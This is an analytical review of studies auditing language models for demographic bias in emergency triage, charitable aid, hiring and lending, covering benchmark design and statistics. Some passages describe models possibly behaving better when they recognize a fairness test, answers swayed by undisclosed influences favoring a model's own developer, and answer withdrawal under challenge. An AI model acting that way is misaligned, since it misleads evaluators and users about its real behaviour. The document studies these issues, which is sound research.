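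The calculation treats the labeled cases and the control cases as separate samples, as do the researchers' t-tests. But every labeled case has a matching control case, and a paired analysis can detect smaller effects. Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment in 50 of 500 control cases and in 65 of the 500 cases with some label. A test for separate samples would show that this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). But if 20 pairs changed from "not indicated" to "indicated" and only five changed the other way, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split (p ≈ 0.004). The paired analysis gets a different result from the same answers because it uses the fact that the other 475 pairs did not change.

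The number of comparisons creates the opposite risk. Comparing 23 labels with the control on four questions for nine models takes 828 tests. At the 5% level, about 41 would be significant by chance if no label had any effect. Omar and colleagues describe no correction for this in the preprint. The mental health results are strong enough that the lack of correction doesn't matter, since many have p-values below 0.001. Some triage results are much weaker. For example, Llama 3.1 70B rated Black patients as urgent slightly more often than control patients, with a p-value of 0.035.

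### Results from nine models

The mental health question produced by far the largest differences. In a regression that combined all nine models, recommendations for a mental health assessment rose by 2.5 to 32 percentage points for bisexual, gay or lesbian, transgender and unhoused patients. The models rated Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients as urgent somewhat more often, but the significant increases on triage were all below 2 points. They also recommended more advanced testing for high-income patients and less for low-income ones, and higher levels of care for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, unhoused and transgender patients.

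The bias score gives each model's average difference from its own control cases, whatever the direction:

| Model | Triage | Further testing | Treatment | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
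| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

On the first three questions, the scores are so low and close together that they are of little use for ranking the models, and some of each score may be noise. On mental health, the highest score is more than ten times the lowest. This range supports the case for a fixed test, because a test on which every model scored the same would be useless for tracking. However, a low score doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment, because a model that recommended an assessment for every patient, or for none, would score zero.

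Omar and colleagues concluded that neither a model's size nor whether it was open-source affected its bias. The table supports the claim about size only in that size had no consistent effect. The larger model had the higher mental health score in the Qwen and Gemma families and the lower one in the Llama family. The claim about open-source models has little support because GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study.

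The researchers also averaged the answers on triage, testing and treatment into an "invasiveness score". Phi-3.5 mini gave scores of 1.45 to 1.47 to several groups, including transgender, Arab and unhoused patients. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave scores of about 0.93 to 0.95 to other groups, including unemployed and low-income patients. Most of this range comes from how much care each model recommends overall, not from the labels. A comparison of two models therefore has to measure each group's scores against the same model's control cases. Otherwise a newer model that orders more tests for everyone could look more biased.

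### Questioning GPT-4o about its answers

Omar and colleagues also wanted to know why GPT-4o's recommendations changed. They chose 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a labeled patient but not for the control, and questioned it about each one separately.

In 30 cases, GPT-4o cited the patient's group to justify its recommendation. It often explained that LGBTQIA+ or unhoused patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors tend to overlook it. The researchers called this explicit bias. They classified the other ten as implicit bias, in which a model's recommendation changes but the model doesn't acknowledge that the patient's group played a part. GPT-4o withdrew its recommendation in 20 of the 30 explicit cases and in four of the ten implicit ones.

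Reports of this result can overstate how general it is. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by the University of California, San Francisco group UCSF CODEX, states that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. That figure matches the result for the explicit cases alone (20 of 30), but across all 40 cases, GPT-4o withdrew 24 recommendations, or 60%.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that GPT-4o had recognized a mistake, because language models often withdraw an answer when a user challenges it, whether or not it was correct. The researchers could have tested for this by challenging GPT-4o in the same way about recommendations that physicians considered correct. If it had withdrawn those just as often, the withdrawals would show only that it changes its answers when challenged. A model's explanation of an earlier answer also may not describe how it produced that answer.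 Ten cases are too few to support the researchers' suggestion that implicit bias is harder to correct.

### What the physicians validated

Two physicians, one from primary care and one from emergency medicine, independently reviewed 200 of the 500 vignettes and found that under 5%, or fewer than ten, needed revision. If the other 300 had flaws at the same rate, fewer than 15 of them would need revision. Errors in the vignettes are therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as those on mental health, particularly since every label appeared with the same 500 cases.

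The physicians looked for clinical errors and stray sociodemographic details, and checked that each patient's age and vital signs fit the complaint. The researchers used a separate statistical analysis to confirm that the mix of cases resembled real emergency visits. Two physicians also found no clinical reason for a mental health assessment in the cases where at least five models had switched to recommending one, but they reviewed only answers that had changed. The preprint doesn't give physicians' answers to all four questions for all 500 cases, so readers can't tell from it how often a model's recommendation for a control case was right.

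Omar and colleagues did not test whether the benchmark gives stable results, since they neither repeated the runs nor tried other wordings of the prompt. They also used only one trait per label, so they could not study combinations such as race and housing.

Later work addressed some of these gaps. Two senior specialists reviewed the cases in the gastroenterology study, and two later versions of the emergency benchmark included combined labels. Tessler and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the emergency benchmark, repeated their runs, but they tested dizziness cases, so their results can't establish how stable the emergency benchmark is.

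### The 2025 journal version

In April 2025, the team published a larger version of the study in *Nature Medicine*. It used 1,000 cases, and nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers. According to TechTarget, half of the cases were real and half were synthetic. Each appeared in 32 versions, 31 with labels and one without. The researchers had acknowledged in the preprint that generated vignettes may lack the complexity of real patients, and the real cases help with this weakness.

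The total number of answers is larger than this description implies. Asking each of nine models four questions, once each, about 32 versions of 1,000 cases would give about 1.15 million answers. The researchers must have asked more questions or repeated some runs, but Mount Sinai doesn't explain which. If they repeated runs, the journal version may contain some of the evidence on stability that the preprint lacks.

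The most important addition was a baseline derived from physicians. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared the models' recommendations with this baseline as well as with each model's own control cases. The control cases alone can show that a label changes a recommendation, but not which recommendation is better. Suppose a model orders advanced imaging for 25% of low-income patients, 30% of control patients and 40% of high-income patients. If physicians would order it for 40%, low-income patients are missing scans they need, and the remedy is to order more for them. If physicians would order it for 25%, high-income patients are getting scans they don't need, and the remedy is to order fewer for them.

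The main results resembled those of the preprint. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and persisted after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. That correction matters most for the smaller effects, such as those on triage. The review also reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. That ratio doesn't give the gap in percentage points, since a ratio of 6.5 could mean 13% compared with 2%, or 91% compared with 14%.

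According to Mount Sinai, the researchers caution that their results describe AI behavior at only one point in time, and they give this as their reason for continued testing. They plan to simulate clinical conversations with several steps and to try models in hospitals, where they could see whether the differences found on vignettes carry over to patient care.

### The rerun on GPT-5

Later in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave the test to GPT-5, using 500 vignettes, 32 labels, a control version and the same four questions. They concluded that GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4o and seemed to be worse on several measures. GPT-5 assigned higher urgency and less advanced testing to several historically marginalized groups, including some defined by a combination of traits. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, whereas GPT-4o did so in 41% to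 73% of cases for similar groups.

More detailed figures are available only secondhand, from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consulting business's AI-generated summary of what appears to be a fuller version of the paper. According to the summary, the largest increase in triage urgency was 7.4%, for Black transgender women. Advanced testing fell by 7.0% for low-income patients and 6.8% for middle-income patients and rose by 2.2% for high-income patients. The summary also lists Black unhoused patients among the groups with a 100% rate on mental health. It gives no figures by group for treatment. These numbers are provisional, and it is unclear whether the changes are in percentage points or relative terms.

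The mental health figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 may not measure the same thing, though comparing them seems to give the most dramatic sign that GPT-5 is worse. The 2024 preprint also contains a 41 and a 73, but as relative increases rather than flagging rates (the shares of cases in which the model recommends an assessment). Omar and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the control group, and 40.6% more likely for transgender men. If the later figures come from these two, the upper one does not concern an LGBTQIA+ group.

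The preprint gives a second number with each percentage, 0.840 for unhoused patients and 0.584 for transgender men. In its triage results, the second number is the difference between the average scores of the labeled and control cases. A difference of 0.050 is reported there as a 2.7% increase, so the control average must have been about 0.050 ÷ 0.027 = 1.85. That is possible only if the researchers scored the two answers as 1 and 2 for this calculation, although they describe a scale that starts at 0. With that scoring, an average of 1.85 would mean that the model rated 85% of control cases as urgent.

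The same calculation for GPT-4o's mental health results gives the following rates:

| Label | Reported increase | Score difference | Implied control rate | Implied rate with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhoused | 73.3% | 0.840 | 15% | 99% |
| Transgender man | 40.6% | 0.584 | 44% | 102% |

A rate of 102% is impossible, and one model can't have two control rates on the same set of control cases, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong or mean something else. But if the first row is right, GPT-4o was already recommending an assessment for nearly every unhoused patient in 2024, and GPT-5's rate of 100% for the same label would be almost no change.

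The GPT-4o figures in the GPT-5 abstract could instead be true flagging rates from the larger journal study. To settle this, the researchers would need to publish each model's flagging rate for every label and for the control cases. The abstract omits GPT-5's control rate, which is especially important. If GPT-5 recommended an assessment for 10% of control patients, a rate of 100% for some labels would be 90 percentage points higher, but if it recommended one for 90% of them, most of the 100% would reflect a general tendency to recommend assessments.

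It is also unclear which GPT-5 the team tested, since OpenAI lists different GPT-5 models as the successors to GPT-4o and to its reasoning model o3. The evidence that GPT-5's recommendations still varied with the label is stronger than the evidence that they varied more than GPT-4o's.

### OpenEvidence

In May 2026, the preprint *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the benchmark to OpenEvidence, a service that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use every day. One might expect a system that consults published evidence to rely less on stereotypes. The researchers used 100 emergency cases and 20 labels and found little difference between groups on triage, testing and treatment. On mental health, they found very large differences:

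| Label | Mental health assessment recommended |
|---|---|
| None (control case) | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Unhoused | 78–87% |

Because this study gives the control rate, its results are easier to interpret than those for GPT-5. The difference for unhoused patients is at least 69 percentage points, far too large to be chance even with 100 cases. The result for Black transgender women is about twice that for transgender patients in general, a difference that a test with only single-trait labels would not have shown.

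The consistency on the other three questions is less informative. If the researchers ran each of the 100 cases once, a comparison of separate samples could reliably detect a rise from 9% to about 23%, but not a much smaller one. The 2024 study found triage differences of only one or two percentage points, and this test could miss differences of that size in OpenEvidence.

The researchers also ran a preregistered analysis of 193 of OpenEvidence's written explanations. They concluded that the disparity lay in the structure and tone of the explanations rather than in the recommendation itself. The explanations may have differed in those ways, but the rise from 9% to 78% is a difference in recommendations. The researchers suggest that basing answers on literature may shift bias from some decisions to others instead of removing it. To test this properly, they would need to run the same underlying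 model with and without access to the literature.

### How fixed the test has been

The emergency benchmark has changed each time researchers have used it:

| Date | Cases | Labels, not counting the control | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 500 | 23 | 9 |
| April 2025 | 1,000 | 31 | 9 |
| 2025, GPT-5 | 500 | 32 | 1 |
| May 2026, OpenEvidence | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Most of these changes had good reasons. More labels made it possible to study combinations of traits, and real cases made the test more realistic. But the changes mean that overall scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. The bias score averages over all the labels, so adding several that strongly affect the mental health question would raise it even if the model stayed the same.

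Researchers can add cases and labels for new questions and still calculate a separate score from the cases and labels that every version of the test shares. They can also run both the old and new models on the current test, if the provider still offers the old model. The GPT-5 abstract describes a "fixed pipeline", but it doesn't specify whether the team ran GPT-4o again or used its earlier results.

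Later papers also use the word "validated" for more than physicians are known to have checked. The GPT-5 abstract describes all 500 vignettes as "physician-validated". If these are the vignettes from 2024, the review described in the preprint covered 40% of them, though physicians may have reviewed the rest since then. The OpenEvidence preprint also calls the benchmark validated, but the physicians in 2024 checked only the content of the vignettes, not the bias score or its use to compare models.

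### Why independent researchers should keep the test

According to OwnYourAI, the GPT-5 paper recommends that anyone who updates a model in a way that changes its clinical answers be required to test it again. Developers would disclose what changed and run their own safety tests. Independent researchers would maintain fixed benchmarks that developers have not optimized their models for.

The argument for having an independent team run the test is that a developer may train a model to do well on a known test without removing the bias. For example, a developer could teach a model to answer "not indicated" whenever an emergency vignette includes a sociodemographic label and a question about mental health. The bias score would fall, but the model might still treat unhoused patients differently when a doctor asked for a treatment plan in ordinary language. An independent team can keep its cases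 from the developer and has less reason to drop a test that gives embarrassing results.

Other researchers need to see the vignettes to check them, as Christian and Mazor did when they found that most of Anthropic's supposedly matched questions differed in words other than the demographic ones. But published vignettes can end up in the training data of later models. One compromise is to publish some vignettes and keep the rest private. If a new model did much better on the public ones than on the private ones, that would suggest it had learned the test.

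The recommended trigger for retesting is also hard to apply, because nobody can know whether an update has changed a model's clinical answers without running some clinical test. In practice, the recommendation means testing after every update, or at least running a small set of cases each time and the full benchmark when the small set shows a change. A fixed test suits this routine well because the team doesn't have to design a new one each time.

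A single result for each model might still miss how much the effect of a patient's traits depends on the medical problem. Tessler and colleagues used 100 synthetic emergency cases of dizziness and asked five yes-or-no questions about each, including whether to refer the patient for mental health care. As in the emergency benchmark, the largest differences concerned mental health, but they went in the opposite direction. The models were 7.7 percentage points less likely to refer patients experiencing homelessness than control patients, and 12.2 points less likely to refer Black transgender women. Every combination was repeated ten times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The complaint and the wording of the question both differed from the benchmark's, and either could explain the reversal. Because the benchmark averages over many complaints, it could show a strong tendency to over-recommend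 mental health care for unhoused patients even if the same model under-recommended it for those with dizziness.

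## The case that the result reflects the test as much as the model

The emergency benchmark and the dizziness test differed in too many ways to show why their results for unhoused patients conflicted. Finding out how much a result depends on the test requires keeping the cases and models the same and changing only the question. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this with requests for charitable aid.

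Lukk wanted to explain why hiring audits disagree. In a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among several candidates but suggested lower salaries for women when judging candidates one at a time. The two tasks differed in both the decision and the number of candidates shown at once, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

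### Charitable aid in three formats

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, guided by 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. Adding names that signal four racial groups and two genders produced 600 versions. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each set. The table compares each group with White claimants, and positive numbers mean the group was treated better.

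| Format | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Ranking, in positions | No clear difference | −0.044 | −0.067 |

Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants all had an advantage over White claimants when the models rated appeals one at a time. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants fell behind White claimants by the equivalent of one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants may have fallen behind too, although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Black claimants lost their advantage but did not fall behind. An auditor would therefore report favoritism toward Asian claimants if they used only ratings, but discrimination against them if they used only rankings.

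The models divided the money less equally when the comparison was less obvious. In transparent sets, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised sets, each person had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that, across many sets, each race had each story equally often. The typical model divided the money equally in only 2% of the disguised sets that varied race. The average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

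Lukk concludes that tests with identical cases understate the disparities the same models produce under more realistic prompts. That is plausible, but some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation raises the average. There is plenty of random variation when the stories differ, but almost none when a model divides equally between identical cases.

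Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that a related mistake can be large. If an auditor compares the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, the spread will look about 2.25 times as large as the noise even when no disparity exists, because six random numbers usually cover a wider range than two. To check Lukk's result, one could rerun the disguised sets with names that all signal the same race and see how large a gap appears by chance.

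The demographic gaps were also small next to the effect of a person's story. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose need came from their own choice. The size of this effect depended on the instructions. On a subset of the appeals, the median model's gap grew from $165 to $381 when the prompt asked who was most deserving. The ranking of the models changed less, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 between the original wording and the variants. This somewhat supports using fixed tests, since a test can exaggerate an effect in every model and still identify which models show it most. But Lukk reports this check only for the stories, not for race or gender.

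### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each area, they took 12 fictional applications or patient descriptions from Morla and colleagues and combined each with the 40 names Lukk had used.

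The models judged these cases in three formats. They rated single cases from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions (whether to shortlist, approve or escalate), and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. The sets came in four kinds:

| Kind of set | The four applications | The four names |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, race | Identical | One for each race |
| Matched, trivial detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | All the same race and gender |
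| Disguised, race | Of different quality | One for each race |
| Placebo | Of different quality | All the same race and gender |

In the disguised sets, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. A difference between races could therefore show up in the averages, even though no single prompt compared otherwise similar people of different races. Any gap between groups in the placebo sets must be due to chance, so these sets provide the check that Lukk's design lacked.

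Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main test whether the hiring difference between Black and White applicants would change direction between rating and ranking. It did not. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial groups and women in each area and format. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The ratings nonetheless look more like partial agreement with Lukk than a failure to replicate. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09. In triage, the advantage was only 0.003 points. The difference between the two studies in hiring is small enough to be chance. The lending result, with a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, would have been significant on its own, but among 36 comparisons a single result needs a p-value below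 about 0.0014 (0.05 ÷ 36) to survive the correction.

### What the null result rules out

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the study is too small. To separate these possibilities, Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test, which asks whether an effect is smaller than a margin set in advance. They took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The effect counts as smaller than the margin if

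$$|\hat{\Delta}| + 1.645 \times SE < \text{margin}$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimated difference and $SE$ its standard error. The first 150 disguised sets in hiring were too few, since they allowed a difference of up to 0.174 positions. After seeing this result, the researchers added 600 sets. The calculation became 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052, which is below 0.067. For ratings in hiring, the bound was 0.084 points, only just below the margin of 0.090.

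| Area | Rating effect as large as Lukk's | Ranking effect as large as Lukk's |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Lending | Ruled out | Still possible |
| Triage | Ruled out | Still possible |

In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences that the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both well above 0.067.

Even in hiring, the ranking test doesn't quite address what Lukk found. It compares Black and White applicants, but its margin is based on the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reversal between rating and ranking for Asian applicants in hiring, but the confidence interval extended about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, while Lukk's ranking penalty was only about 0.06 standard deviations.

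The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The analysis can therefore find moderate disparities in rankings, but this check doesn't show that it can find one as small as Lukk's.

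The yes-or-no results may be the most useful to an employer. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points among large American employers. Even if the models' results depend partly on the test's format, they are precise enough to be informative. With these applications and prompts, any shortlisting gap against Black applicants is probably no more than half a point.

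Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. Asian claimants again fell behind in the rankings and Black claimants again had an advantage in the ratings, but both differences could be due to chance. Something in the aid materials may therefore produce the reversal, perhaps the subject or the way Lukk wrote the appeals. Another possible cause is that Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties.

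### Why ties between identical applications give no estimate

When the four applications in a set were identical except for names signaling different races, the models tied all four in 100% of sets. The instructions allowed ties, and four copies of one application deserve a tie, so a model with a slight preference for White names could give this answer as easily as a model with no preference. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models are fair, or that they were hiding a preference because the test was obvious. Employers almost never face identical applications, and a slight preference could matter when they choose among real applicants.

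In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the models also tied 100% of the sets that varied only a hobby or neighborhood, just as they did when only race varied. This weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk observed that models divided money equally when only race or gender differed but almost never when only the cause of the need differed, and inferred that equal treatment was specific to protected traits. But the cause of someone's need, unlike most hobbies, can be a reason to give them more or less.

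Forbidding ties creates a different problem. Some of Lukk's models gave tied ranks anyway, in 6.8% of transparent sets that varied race. A model that follows the instructions has to put identical applications in some order, and its choice may depend mainly on which one it read first. Vohra and Ravikiran left out a forced ranking for this reason, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether forcing an order would have produced the reversal in hiring.

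The emergency benchmark avoids this problem because the model decides about one patient at a time. It never sees the Black and White versions of a case together, so it has no opportunity to tie them.

### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit verdicts reflect the audit's design more than demographic bias. But the evidence that list position had the larger effect is weak, because the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. The safer conclusion is that an arbitrary feature of the list mattered about as much as race or gender did.

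*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, found a larger effect of the order in which people were listed. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. In the 12 where being chosen is good, such as promotions and mortgages, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so women came first as often as men and the order can't explain the preference for women.

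The order effect could easily hide the preference for women in a less careful audit. Suppose the effects of order and gender simply add together. If an auditor always listed the man first, the models would choose him in about 50 + 7.2 − 6.4 = 50.8% of cases, and the auditor would report almost no bias. If the auditor always listed the woman first, the models would choose her in about 63.6% of cases.

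Both effects largely disappeared when being chosen was bad for the person, as in layoffs and evictions. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models favored women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women almost equally when judging résumés one at a time. As in Lukk's study, the conclusion about bias depended on whether the models saw one candidate or several.

Auditors can balance the order in which candidates appear, as Lukk, Rozado, and Vohra and Ravikiran did. If they don't, a change in how strongly models respond to order can look like a change in bias. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), order has a pronounced effect on models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none on models that reason at length before answering. An employer who always listed men first and then replaced a small model with a reasoning model could see men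 chosen less often, even if the two models treated gender identically.

### Wording, context and the decision requested

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two other wordings of their hiring instructions. With one, Black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants, because the researchers had made a mistake in matching names with applications. They cycled through both lists, and the cycles lined up, so each application received only some of the names, and Black names went to weaker applications. Even with the original wording, applications given Black names averaged 2.96 points and those given White names 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01, and a rerun with evenly distributed names confirmed that it was close to zero. Christian and Mazor had found a similar problem in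 Anthropic's questions.

These rewordings left the purpose of the request unstated. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied prompts that make a test's purpose more obvious. They gave six open models descriptions of people, such as a person with long hair, and measured which pronouns the models preferred. Some prompts also mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different pronouns), the added wording shifted most models' preferences by about 0.5, generally away from "he" and toward "they". In an older test of whether models associate certain activities with women or men, adding the words "Gender Bias Test:" cut one model's bias score from 0.80 to 0.19.

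Some of the pronoun shift may simply reflect a change in the question, since a prompt for a "gendered pronoun" is different from a prompt for any word. In the multiple-choice prompts that Gao and Kreiss list, "they" is an option only in the pronoun version. The result for "Gender Bias Test:" doesn't have this problem because the answer options stayed the same. But these were small models choosing words, so the effect may be much larger or smaller when a large model makes a decision about a job applicant.

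Realistic detail in the prompt can also change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, so their finding of almost no shortlisting gap may not hold for an employer whose prompt includes such detail.

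Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that those gaps favored Black and female candidates, but their own study found an advantage for men. They gave five models 2,484 résumés in versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Acting as either a recruiter or a senior hiring expert, the models estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In both roles, every model estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. The lists of jobs tilted only slightly toward management for men.

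However, the researchers had changed more than gender between the two versions of each résumé. They had also added words such as "decisive" to the men's résumés and "empathetic" to the women's. In a smaller experiment that used the same descriptive words for both, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Whether an auditor finds a gap in the same résumés can therefore depend on the choice of output and role.

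*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) adds that it is hard to predict whether a change in test format will increase or reduce bias. Across 18 models, hiring results departed further from the study's standard of fairness when models scored candidates and drew up a shortlist than when they compared candidates directly. In the study that Rozado cites, by contrast, direct comparison brought out more bias for women and men. Asking the models in the 2026 study to explain their choices also tended to increase bias.

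### Whether models recognize a fairness test

If models recognize a test and behave better during it, the score will understate bias in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by showing each model a request it had received and asking what the request was for. They used both a multiple-choice question, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the options, and an open-ended question. The table gives the share of requests that the models called a fairness or bias test.

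| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race | 74% | 5% |
| One application | About 50% | 0% |

Models clearly detect something unusual about four copies of the same application. But the multiple-choice question greatly overstates recognition of the other requests. Models labeled 74% of the placebo sets as fairness tests, even though these sets contained no comparison between races. The models' free-form answers may understate recognition, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored these answers with keywords they had not checked against human judgments.

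Studies of other kinds of tests have also found that results depend on the question asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. For some transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the request, but nearly always did when asked where the transcript came from. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, though model size may explain part of the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models also distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones.

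A model can recognize a test without changing its answer because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran could not examine whether recognition was linked to demographic bias, because the sets that models recognized as tests were also the ones with identical applications, and the models called a tie in every one. Gao and Kreiss decline to attribute their results to test awareness. A model may instead have learned from its training text that careful, gender-neutral language usually follows prompts of this kind.

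A public test could become less informative as models improve and recognize it more often. Suppose a model favors White applicants by 10 percentage points in ordinary use but shows no preference when it recognizes a test. If one version recognizes 20% of the test cases and the next recognizes 80%, the gap measured on the same test will fall from 8 points to 2, while the gap in ordinary use stays at 10.

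Tests of whether models disclose what influences their answers have had a similar problem. Researchers used to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model disclosed using it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Value Leakage* (2026) that these tests now often reveal less because recent models ignore the hints. They designed new tasks and found undisclosed influences in every leading model they tested. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI.

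Tests that present one case at a time may be less exposed to this problem. When the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study saw one application at a time, they never spontaneously described it as a fairness test. But those applications conveyed race only through a name. An emergency note that calls the patient a "Black transgender woman" is more conspicuous, so models may recognize it as a test more often. Researchers who rerun the emergency benchmark could check this by asking each new model an open-ended question about the purpose of the vignettes. If recognition rose between two versions while the measured bias fell, they would have reason to doubt the improvement.

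## The case that audit results expire when the model changes

Even a well-designed audit describes only the model it tested. Most organizations use a model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which can alter, replace or withdraw it while the organization still relies on the old audit. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, argues that audit results therefore expire, and that the provider controls when this happens.

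Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in how each model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed what it had changed. Facchini also cites a 2025 study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions stayed largely consistent between an early and a late version. A model can evidently change on some tasks and not on others, so auditors have to retest each kind of decision when the model changes.

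### One audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini asked models to act as venture capitalists. Each prompt described a startup and its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founder's name signaled a gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The founder had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run.

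The runs took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. The main result is the elite premium, the extra money that a founder from an elite university receives. Facchini expresses it as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation $s$ of the amounts:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

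By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, since education is not a protected trait and investors may have economic reasons to value it. The study needed an effect that was large and common to all models, so that a change would stand out from random variation.

### The same snapshot a year later

Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini used its April 14, 2025 snapshot and identical prompts both times. The table gives five of the nine effects in the audit, measured as $d$.

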